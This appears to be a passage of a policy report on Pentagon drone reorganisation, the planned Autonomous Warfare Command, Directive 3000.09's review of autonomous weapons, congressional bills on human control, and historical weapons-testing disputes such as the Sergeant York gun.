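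There are good administrative reasons for such rules. Small drones need frequent redesign, and a single buyer can require them all to use compatible radios and software. The MQ-25 has to work with a carrier's catapults, fuel system and crowded deck, which the Navy understands better than a new office would. The Air Force had ordered its uncrewed wingmen into production only 12 days before the memo, and moving the program to an office without a director could have delayed it.

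But a drone's size also affects whom it threatens. A large uncrewed jet or armed ship might replace a fighter or a destroyer, but a quadcopter cannot. An official trying to protect pilots could therefore write almost the same rule for aircraft as one trying to divide the work efficiently.

The rules for other machines help distinguish between the two explanations. Hegseth gave armour officers no exemption and set no weight limit for ground vehicles, so the manager would control a robotic tank as heavy as a crewed one, unless it was already a major program. The manager also controls underwater vessels of any size, but must coordinate with the submarine portfolio manager, Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher. Surface vessels also have no general size limit, only the named exception.

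If size alone explained the limits, we would expect them on ships and tanks too. Aviators, submariners and surface officers all kept something that armour officers did not, roughly as a theory of branch power would predict. There may be a more mundane explanation. The Pentagon already sorts drone aircraft by weight, so the memo's drafters had a ready cutoff for aircraft and might not have had one for tanks.

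The surface vessel may have been left out to avoid disrupting its purchase. According to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*, the Navy had just reorganised its uncrewed programs and changed how it would buy this vessel, partly on advice from the Government Accountability Office. Companies were preparing their demonstrations, and another change of management might have set them back. The vessel also stayed with Rebecca Gassler's robotics office. An official who mainly wanted to protect crewed ships might have preferred to give it to the people who buy crewed ships, though Gassler's plan already keeps those ships in charge.

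The 2027 requests for the excluded programs, the MQ-25 and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, come to about $3.2 billion, or roughly 4 per cent of the $74 billion total. The manager therefore has a large budget but cannot spend it on the aircraft most likely to change what pilots do.

Size, cost and timing can explain all four exclusions even if no branch asked for protection. The next large uncrewed ship should be a better test of whether branches seek it. Hegseth exempted only the "current" medium vessel, so a new class would go to the manager by default. If the Navy obtains another exception for a program that has barely started, disruption will be a much weaker excuse. Hegseth or Feinberg can also move any system into or out of the manager's control at will, and a service that dislikes the manager's decisions has a reason to keep asking for such moves.

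### The plan for a robotics command

The portfolio manager had no authority over operations, which left that role open to a military command. On 29 April 2026 Hegseth had told the House Armed Services Committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. MeriTalk explains that a sub-unified command is a headquarters inside a larger combatant command, set up for a particular mission, region or function.

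In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense bill directing the Pentagon to consider a separate combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that a four-star general would lead it. The command would have special authority over testing and a limited power to buy commercial drones quickly. Congressional staff said the idea drew partly on Ukraine, which created a separate drone force in 2024, and on Russia, which followed in 2025.

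The bill allowed this but did not require it. When Hegseth created the portfolio manager about three weeks later, *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, raised the possibility that he had done so to make the senators' command unnecessary. If that was his plan, he had abandoned it by 30 September, when he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters covering the whole military.

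In a speech to troops at Quantico, Hegseth based his case for the command on the need to adapt. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars", he said, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He wanted to "fuse procurement with operations" so that the people fighting with a drone could work directly with the engineers who modify it. Under the usual arrangement, a combatant commander who finds that an enemy has learned to jam a drone must ask a service for a better one, whereas the new command could pay for the change itself.

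That would require what Hegseth called "service-like authorities". The phrase implies that a combatant command would take over some of the services' work of recruiting, training and equipping forces, but officials have not yet decided which parts. A headquarters that can only set training standards would be a much smaller change than one that can buy drones and manage careers.

West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the planning team, Project Agincourt. Their 30 November memo committed them to consulting Congress on the authorities by 31 December and sending President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

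Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command must be authorised by law. West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This might be enough to start work, but a later secretary could withdraw the delegated powers with a memo. A branch that disliked the command would then have good reason to cooperate outwardly while waiting for that to happen.

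The command's funding is also uncertain. The start-up money is to come from a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that its passage was in doubt. Even if the bill passes, it would provide one-time funding of a kind that Senate appropriators have criticised, and the command would have to compete for regular money later, when the services might be less generous. Mark Cancian of CSIS, reviewing this and Hegseth's other new initiatives in *Reshaping Defense* (2026), wrote that all of them "face a long process".

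### How the services have responded

The most open objection came from outside the Pentagon. On 30 June the Air & Space Forces Association, a private group that supports the Air Force and Space Force, wrote to the leaders of the Senate committee that their version of the command "would greatly complicate the development, acquisition and operational use" of uncrewed systems. The Air Force has more large drones than any other service and therefore more to lose, but the objection could still be right.

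The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the vice chief of staff to establish the Army's own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also told the Army's acquisition chief to put one office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems. Telle cited the speech as his guidance (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The Army therefore appeared to be following Hegseth's direction, but an Army headquarters may now be running the Army's drones before the joint command has a building.

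Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants every service to set up a component command. A component is one service's contribution to a combatant command. Its head takes operational orders from the combatant commander but usually depends on the service for people, equipment and a next posting. The joint command will gain a strong ally if the Army fills its component with ambitious officers and lets them press for new drones, but it will have little more than a formal structure if the Army sends officers whom the older branches can spare.

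Previous reforms suggest that the services have time to defeat a new organisation. The Army created a four-star Futures Command in 2018 to modernise its weapons and improve how it buys them. In 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to consolidate the command, in a directive that also told the service to "overcome parochial interests" (Military Times, 2025). The Army then merged it with its training and doctrine command.

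The Air Force had a similar experience with its Integrated Capabilities Command, which was meant to plan new weapons across the whole service. It ended the project and moved the work into its headquarters, where a chief modernization officer was to take over by April 2026, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Update on recent DAF efforts*. Neither case proves that a branch was responsible for ending the reform. Merging headquarters saves money and reduces the number of generals needed, and the planners may do better work closer to the budget. But a young officer deciding whether to join a robotics command would notice how briefly these organisations lasted.

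Erin Dumbacher and Michael Horowitz warned in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions* that Hegseth's wider effort to buy weapons faster could run into the same bureaucratic obstacles as earlier attempts.

The new career fields are meant to give people a reason to stay. Hegseth said at Quantico that each military department would phase in new occupational specialties for autonomy because the force needed "institutional knowledge and career paths". Army Special Forces has trained its first robotics technician integrators, a job the rest of the Army is considering, according to a DefenseScoop headline in October.

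Personnel offices use an occupational specialty to decide whom to train and where to send them, but a specialty does not guarantee anyone the commands that lead to senior rank. A technician specialty helps even less, because technicians do not normally compete for those commands. Officers who enter the field in 2027 would not reach the top ranks until about the 2050s, so the specialties will have to last through several changes of defense secretary.

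### What happened to special operations and cyber

US Special Operations Command is the best precedent for giving a combatant command some of a service's powers. In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended when a collision at a desert refuelling site killed eight people. The aircrews and troops came from different services and had trained together too little. Many officers in the older branches regarded special operations as a sideline, and the services had cut these forces heavily after Vietnam.

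Congress created U.S. Special Operations Command in 1986, despite opposition from Pentagon leaders. It gave the command its own budget and let it develop and buy equipment specific to special operations, while the services continued to pay for ordinary items such as standard rifles. The services also kept control of promotions, though Congress required the special operations commander to monitor them. When the Pentagon was slow to carry out the reform, Congress passed more laws.

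The Army made Special Forces a separate branch in 1987, which allowed officers to stay in that field and command larger and larger units. In 2003 Peter Schoomaker, a former head of Special Operations Command, became the Army's top officer. He had started out in armour, so this came 16 years after the reform rather than a full career later. It is hard to know how much the law contributed, because the wars after 2001 created enormous demand for these troops.

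Some of the reform is unfinished. In November 2026 Hegseth proposed changes that could give the civilian office overseeing special operations a $45 million budget and 100 staff, if Congress agrees (Myers, 2026, *The civilian office overseeing special operations forces could get $45 million budget*).

Cyber Command shows what can happen when a command depends on the services for its people. It began in 2010 as a sub-unified command and became a full combatant command in 2018. Congress later gave it more control over money for cyber forces, but the services still supply most of its personnel. A critic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* blamed its shortages on cyber not being any service's first priority, and argued that the Pentagon's new plan for supplying cyber forces treats only symptoms. The plan's defenders want to give it time, and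 at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in January 2026, one participant described it as a way to provide the professionals the field needs.

The table compares the powers of these organisations. The entries for Autonomous Warfare Command are plans.

| Organisation | Money | Buying | People | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit | Its own, mainly for prototypes | Prototypes, with services usually buying in quantity | Its own staff and people on loan | None |
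| Replicator | Temporary | Through DIU and service programs | No forces of its own | None |
| Portfolio manager | Can direct changes to services' drone budgets | Approves programs and directs contracting offices | Can hire and borrow, but services promote their officers | None |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Start-up money depends on a pending bill | Seeks authority from Congress | Services supply components and new career fields | Would direct assigned forces |
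| Special Operations Command | Its own budget | Specialised equipment | Services promote, and the command monitors | Directs assigned forces |
| Cyber Command | Growing control over cyber budgets | Limited | Services supply most of them | Directs assigned forces |

Special Operations Command and Cyber Command both rely on the services for people, so a shared budget line cannot explain why Special Operations Command found it easier to build a profession. The Army probably helped by creating a Special Forces branch. If so, the career fields the services design for robotics may matter more than the exact powers Congress gives the new headquarters.

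Even a successful command can be reorganised. In December 2025, officials described a plan to downgrade the special operations, space and cyber commands and place them under a new US Global Command, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Hegseth announced another command of this kind nine months later.

### Whether drones should have their own command

Supporters of a separate command can point out that the branches have had plenty of time, citing the Army's Shadow and the Navy's abandoned strike drone. A commander whose whole job is autonomous warfare would have no fighter or crewed ship programs to protect, and could move money between air, sea and ground drones, which no branch can do.

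Central buying should also help the services adapt faster, since one software fix could go to all of them. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone whose design depends on a yearly budget cycle will often be out of date. In a memo on the day of his speech, Hegseth described the goal as a system "whose output is not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt".

Opponents have a good argument that small attack drones cannot be managed like commando teams, which can train apart from the rest of the Army and join it for a mission. A small attack drone is useful to almost every infantry platoon, and the platoon has to practise with it every week. If a distant headquarters controls the drones and the experts, infantry officers may come to see drones as someone else's responsibility. The Royal Navy's experience between the world wars, when another service controlled its aircraft,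 is a warning of this risk.

American naval aviation did better with an organisation inside the service. William Moffett's bureau had wide powers, but its officers still served in the fleet they were trying to change. The Army's new command could resemble that bureau if Telle's successors give it similar powers. This is probably the best answer to people who think only a joint command can overcome the older branches, though it depends on Army leaders wanting the new command to succeed.

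A congressional staffer described a compromise that Pentagon officials have debated for years, in which a central organisation would take charge while the technology is young and later return parts of the work to the services. This makes sense for small drones, because common standards are valuable and no service has settled on how to fight with them. It suits an aircraft like the MQ-25 less well, since the MQ-25 is useful only as part of a carrier's air wing.

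Returning Autonomous Warfare Command's work to the branches would be difficult, because by the time the technology matures the command would have generals, contractors and supporters in Congress, and it would be competing for missions like any other part of the military. Its officers might recommend a drone swarm where an artillery battery or a crewed aircraft would do the job better. Congress could write a review date into the law now, before officers' careers depend on the command.

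## Who writes the rules on human control

Like the existing services, a robotics command would have to follow Directive 3000.09 before it could use a weapon that picks its own targets. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed the current one in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It sets out a procedure, and its effect depends largely on who decides that a weapon can skip that procedure.

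### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense requires senior review for autonomous weapons, including those that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects
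- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for example by jamming them

Of the two exemptions for defensive weapons, the one for defending uncrewed craft is broader because it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed craft or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire.

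An old missile with added autonomy counts as a new autonomous weapon, so the service must still submit it for review. An approved weapon also needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule is easy to apply when the Army wants an anti-radar drone to hunt tanks, but harder when engineers update a drone's software every two weeks, because each update may be minor even if a year of them might add up to a substantial change.

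### What the signers must see

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them sign both times.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
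| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
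| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Neither list includes a numerical standard. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive sets none, so the signers decide case by case what levels are acceptable.

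The first approval also comes fairly late, just before formal development. For major programs, that stage begins at Milestone B, and for others, after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. A branch can therefore have a working prototype, and officers enthusiastic about it, before anyone outside the service has to approve the weapon.

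A working group helps the signers. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. None of them represents a service, which should make it harder for one branch to block another's weapon in the group. But the Joint Staff's officers come from the services, and most will go back to them.

Any of the four officials who sign at either stage can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. A waiver removes the need for the signatures but not the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. Since June 2026 the manager who buys most of the Pentagon's drones has reported directly to the deputy secretary, so the official who can waive the review is also responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly.

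### What the services decide for themselves

The civilian secretaries of the military departments decide which weapons to submit. They can ask the working group whether a weapon needs review, but they don't have to. Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record whenever officials conclude that a weapon is exempt, once before development and once before fielding. The directive doesn't require an outsider to check that conclusion.

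The services write doctrine, run most of the tests, and certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. They also arrange the legal reviews, and for exempt weapons the directive gives the Pentagon's general counsel a role only in significant legal issues. The lawyers assess whether a weapon is consistent with the law of war. They don't decide how much time an operator should have to think, so a weapon can pass the legal review and still leave its operator very little time.

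Under the directive, the commander of US Special Operations Command has the same duties as the service secretaries, presumably because that command buys some of its own equipment. If Congress gives Autonomous Warfare Command "service-like authorities", its commander could reasonably ask for the same duties. If the request were granted, the command would decide which of its own drones need the review.

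The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also suits the older branches. A branch that has an operator choose the targets avoids the review and keeps a job for its own people. The Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen semi-autonomous, and fighter pilots will direct them. That may be the safest arrangement, but the classification does not show whether the Air Force chose it for safety, to speed up approval or to preserve the pilots' role.

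### Two imaginary weapons

Suppose the Army's artillery branch wants a loitering munition that searches a box of 10 by 10 kilometres for up to an hour and attacks any rocket launcher of a particular model. The munition would need senior review under the directive because it selects its own target, isn't defending anything, and has a lethal warhead. The officers might hope to call it semi-autonomous because a person chose the box and the model, but a model of vehicle is not a "specific target group" under the directive.

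Before development, the artillery officers must show that the munition will stop when the hour is up or when it drifts out of the box. They must also account for the risk to bystanders. Say the box contains 5 launchers and 400 civilian trucks, and the software recognises every launcher but mistakes one truck in 200 for a launcher. There are then seven vehicles that the munition would attack, and two of them are trucks. If it is equally likely to come across any of the seven first, the chance that it attacks a truck is

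2 / (5 + 2) ≈ 0.29.

The software classifies 99.5 per cent of trucks correctly, but the munition would still hit a truck in more than a quarter of its attacks. The signers could accept that risk in a desert where there are in fact almost no trucks, and refuse it near a town. If they approved the munition only for deserts, the Army would need a new review before using it near a town.

Suppose the Navy wants an automatic gun for a small uncrewed patrol boat, to shoot at attacking speedboats and drones. In the first design, nobody can stop the gun once it is switched on, because the surface officers who wrote the requirement expect an enemy to jam the radio. That makes the gun an autonomous weapon without supervision, so it needs the review.

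The designers then add a satellite link, a video feed and a stop button. If these let an operator step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", the gun counts as an operator-supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel. It is then exempt as long as it targets only objects.

How much control the button adds depends on the time available. A speedboat at 40 knots covers about 20.6 metres a second. If the gun detects it at 2 kilometres and opens fire at 1 kilometre, the operator has

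1,000 / 20.6 ≈ 49 seconds

to notice that the crew are fishermen. An operator who watches six patrol boats, three of which meet a speedboat at the same moment, has about 16 seconds for each. Someone could argue that this is not real supervision. The Navy would settle that argument itself, unless it chose to ask the working group.

The artillery officers could also avoid the review by having the munition send back a picture and wait for a soldier to select the launcher. They would have to remove the autonomous mode, since a weapon with both modes still needs review. This change would protect the truck drivers better than the stop button protects the fishermen, because the munition could not attack until a soldier had looked at the picture. But the munition would again need a radio link, as the infantry's drone would.

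### A review with no known cases

In 2019, seven years after Carter issued the directive, the Pentagon said no weapon had required the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so a few committees may know more than the public.

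The directive may have deterred programs. An officer with a small budget might well drop an idea that three senior officials must approve twice, especially if colleagues wrongly believe that the Pentagon bans such weapons. Horowitz said in 2023 that the rewrite was partly meant to create a common understanding of the text "both inside and outside the Pentagon", which suggests that people had misread it. The rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits and that its flowchart and working group would help programs get through the process.

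Deterrence is hard to prove because an officer who gives up an idea early leaves little record. The services had also turned away from such weapons when no directive existed to deter them. For example, the Air Force and Navy developed Tacit Rainbow, a missile that would loiter and attack radars, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 1991.

There is better evidence that companies and program offices have designed weapons, or at least operated them, in ways that avoid the rule. According to Just Security, only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous in the field. Anduril's Altius drones are an example. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, which Replicator later bought, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but people still piloted them for most of the flight. The motive may have been commanders' distrust of the machines rather than a wish to avoid the review.

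The remaining possibility is that no weapon was ready. The Harpy could attack radars by itself decades ago, but radars are unusually easy targets because they broadcast their position. Picking out a tank among trees is much harder, as the continued reliance on human pilots in Ukraine suggests. For weapons that hunt vehicles or people, immature technology probably explains the silence in most of the years before 2019. It explains less of the silence now, when the Pentagon is working on projects such as Whiplash, which aims to produce armed autonomous jet skis and could eventually need the review.

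The written records of exemptions could help distinguish between these explanations. If the services often removed an autonomous mode shortly before declaring a weapon exempt, that would suggest they were designing around the rule. If the weapons rarely had such a mode in the first place, the technology or the commanders' caution would look more important. Congress could request these records without requesting secret details of any weapon.

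### Limits set by a supplier

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the order implied a reassessment of earlier departmental restraints. Anthropic had safeguards against the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, set off tensions over those limits, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

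A senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict contract limits could "threaten military missions", the radio station WCBM reported. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its limit was stricter than the directive, which allows such weapons once the right officials have approved them.

The two sides disagreed partly about the technology and partly about who should decide. Even an official who believes the model is too unreliable for the job can object to a company having the last word, because voters can't remove a supplier as they can a president. A company can also accept the government's authority over war but refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, as a maker of aircraft parts might.

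*The Governor's Dilemma* (Abbott et al., 2020) argues that rulers need competent helpers, but competence gives those helpers power and makes them harder to control. If the Pentagon cannot build a leading AI model itself, it has to rely on the few companies that can. It can gain control by switching to a more compliant supplier, but it may lose some competence if that supplier's model is worse or its engineers are less willing to report faults.

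The directive covers this kind of supplier only in part. Its 2023 text requires tests of the AI inside a weapon, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. But the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which may leave out a model that only recommends targets to a commander. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon, some of these models could need senior review, and their makers would have to provide evidence for that review.

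### The missing revision

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June. Its stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It allowed 90 days for revising Directive 3000.09, a period that ended on 3 September, and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that.

Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they also make the rule less settled. If a weapon takes four years to get from formal development to fielding, the rule would be reviewed about four times along the way, and a branch that disliked a safety requirement could delay meeting it in the hope that the next version would drop it. A yearly review could also tighten the rule soon after an accident, which a ten-year gap like the one between the first two major versions would not allow.

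Senator Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with six questions. Besides friendly fire, he asked about harm to civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon regularly briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm.

Gallego's least familiar argument is that an enemy might cause an accident on purpose. Suppose an American drone guards an air base in an allied country, and an enemy learns to make a school bus look like an attacking vehicle. The enemy could let the drone destroy the bus and wait for the host government to close the base, without having to defeat the drone. Gallego thought weapons fielded in haste would be easier to manipulate this way. Testers looking for such tricks need time to find them, though a longer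 review would not guarantee protection.

In early December, three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, so the Pentagon could not lawfully keep a revision from Congress for longer than that. Until the Pentagon issues a new text, the 2023 version remains in force.

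### What Congress might write into law

According to Just Security, five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June. Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on defense matters, wrote one of the bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee, with the agreement of its Republican majority, put much of it into the committee's draft of the annual defense bill. The committee also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

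The Senate draft would turn the directive's review process into law and add detail on what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses, and could not let AI make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. DOT&E, the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut heavily, would check that weapons work in realistic conditions.

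Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the sequence that leads to a strike. That may overstate its effect, since the same draft, according to Liang, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. If operators must be able to supervise every weapon throughout its mission, the imaginary artillery munition, which hunts for an hour without a radio link, would be illegal, even though three officials could approve it today. If supervision can end at launch, the new law would change much less. Courts rarely settle such questions about weapons, so Pentagon lawyers would probably choose between the two readings.

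The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but gives it more freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the House bill did not strengthen the requirements for human control. In July, Representative Don Beyer and a Republican colleague proposed a separate bill to put human oversight into law. According to Axios, Beyer argued that machines must never decide on their own to kill someone. Taken literally, his principle would rule out more than the Senate draft does.

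The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that House Republicans planned to attach a disputed law on voter identification. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before, also over the war. That vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed to open debate, according to POGO, a watchdog group, which wrote in September that talks between the chambers were about to start. In mid-November Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology shared with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). No agreed text was public by early December, so the rules on human control were delayed by disputes that had little to do with them.

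### Who gains when a rule moves

When a rule moves from a service to the Pentagon, the final say passes from the service's leaders to the officials who sign. Two of the three signatures on each approval belong to civilians, who have no branch career to protect. The vice chairman comes from a branch but can stop a weapon only by refusing to sign, and cannot revive one that a service never submitted. A new robotics branch might welcome outside approval as a way to win other officers' trust. But the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite a directive as easily as issue one, and the current leaders want to move quickly.

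Putting the rule on human control into law would give congressional committees more power and make the rule harder to reverse. Service leaders could no longer get it changed quietly, though they might gain allies among members of Congress who also want to protect a shipyard or an air base. Contractors would know what to build for several years, but they could lose money if the law banned a product they had already developed.

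The wording of a law on human control could favour some branches over others. A requirement for constant supervision would barely affect fighter pilots who direct uncrewed jets by radio from nearby, but it would seriously hinder a submerged drone armed with torpedoes, because radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. Submariners who feared competition from such a drone could protect their own boats by supporting the requirement on moral grounds. The Senate draft also makes its proposed robotics command responsible for developing doctrine, so the services could lose some of their say over how operators use the weapons as well as how engineers build them.

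A supplier's limit differs in that it can apply to every service at once, through any system that uses the supplier's model. It sets back officers who want more autonomy in weapons and gives those who want to keep people in charge a convenient reason to refuse it. The limit lasts only as long as the Pentagon needs that supplier, and competitors with fewer limits could take the contract.

The "any lawful use" policy, which Hegseth imposed on suppliers, takes this power away from the companies and makes the meaning of "lawful" more important. Lawyers who review weapons for the services do much of the work of deciding what is lawful, so the policy may also give the services more influence over what their machines can do.

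## Who tests, and who can stop a weapon

Lawyers can approve a weapon from its design and the plans for using it, but someone still has to test whether it works. In the United States, the service that wants to buy the weapon does most of this testing. The general who sponsors a new drone and the colonel who tests it belong to the same service, which could lose money after a bad result, while one of its branches could lose a new mission. The colonel can please the general without falsifying anything, by picking an easy target, flying in good weather or discarding an awkward trial for a reason that sounds fair. One person interviewed for *Test subject*, an article on Pentagon testing, compared this arrangement to letting students "grade their own papers".

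Rival branches have a motive to expose a lenient test, but they can do so only if they know the results. Hardly anyone knew the Sergeant York gun's test results in its early years.

### The Sergeant York

In 1977 the US Army began work on the Sergeant York, an automatic anti-aircraft gun to protect its front-line forces from helicopters and low-flying planes. It had a crew of three and carried two 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis, with a radar to find targets and a computer to control the guns. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion.

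Army managers wanted the gun quickly. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), they scheduled less testing than usual before production and limited information about the program to a few officials. They also agreed to fixed prices for the first three years of production, with deadlines set by the calendar rather than by how well the gun worked. The fixed prices held costs down, but they also gave officials a reason to keep buying despite serious technical problems, because waiting would mean losing those prices.

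The Army approved production of the gun in May 1982, but soldiers did not use it in a realistic mock battle until the spring of 1985. To pass, it had to reduce losses from air attack by 27 to 36 per cent compared with the Vulcan, the older gun it would replace. Testers ran 51 valid half-hour trials.

Several groups of officials then judged the results. The Army's experimentation centre thought 51 trials might be too few, so it gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency reanalysed the trials without some in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard for protecting troops. The Army secretary's office, which gave the official verdict, called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan.

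DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, used the same data and disagreed. It found that the gun did not adequately protect the troops and was out of action too often. The Army required it to be ready 90 per cent of the time, but in the trials it was ready at most 64 per cent of the time. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger agreed with DOT&E and cancelled the program in August 1985. The Pentagon had by then paid $1.8 billion, according to Time.

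The Pentagon later said that the Army's final assessment was more favorable because better data had become available. That may be partly true, but it does not explain why DOT&E reached the opposite conclusion. The famous stories about the gun are less reliable than the test results. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, warned that some may be untrue, including one about the radar mistaking a latrine fan for a target.

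A similarly hurried plan worked for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a rocket launcher that the Army fielded in about six years. GAO pointed out that the launcher did not have to find individual targets or hit moving ones, and that the Army had left time for a final operational test before full production. Autonomous weapons that hunt vehicles are more like the Sergeant York, because they must find individual targets that may be moving.

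### The Bradley

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries soldiers into battle. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel, James Burton, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. He struggled for years to get the Army to agree, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that when the Army did fire at Bradleys, it set up the tests in ways that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He also warned that ammunition stored in the vehicle would be a major hazard to the crew. The Army's report did not estimate casualties.

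Congress then required realistic live-fire tests before a major weapon could go into full production, and ordered further tests of the Bradley. The services had been wary of such tests when the defense secretary's staff proposed them in 1983 for aircraft, armoured vehicles and ships. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) reports that the Marine Corps advised against them, the Army and Navy wanted more study, and the Air Force agreed with conditions. The program that followed left out ships. Its first armour tests began almost two years late, largely because testers and Pentagon officials disagreed about aims and methods. Planning for the aircraft tests went fairly smoothly.

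### An independent tester

Congress had created DOT&E in September 1983, after the Senate voted for it by 91 to 5. The Sergeant York gun's decisive trials came two years later, though there were already doubts about the gun in 1983 and people often cite it as a reason for creating the office. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), the broader reason was that conflicts of interest had led to poor testing and to weapons that performed badly in the field. In a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress also mention the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

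Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon cannot go beyond a small first batch until its initial operational test is complete. The Pentagon's testing director must report to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat, but cannot cancel the weapon. POGO notes that the secretary can order full production and Congress can pay for it even after a damning report, as they did with the F-35 fighter.

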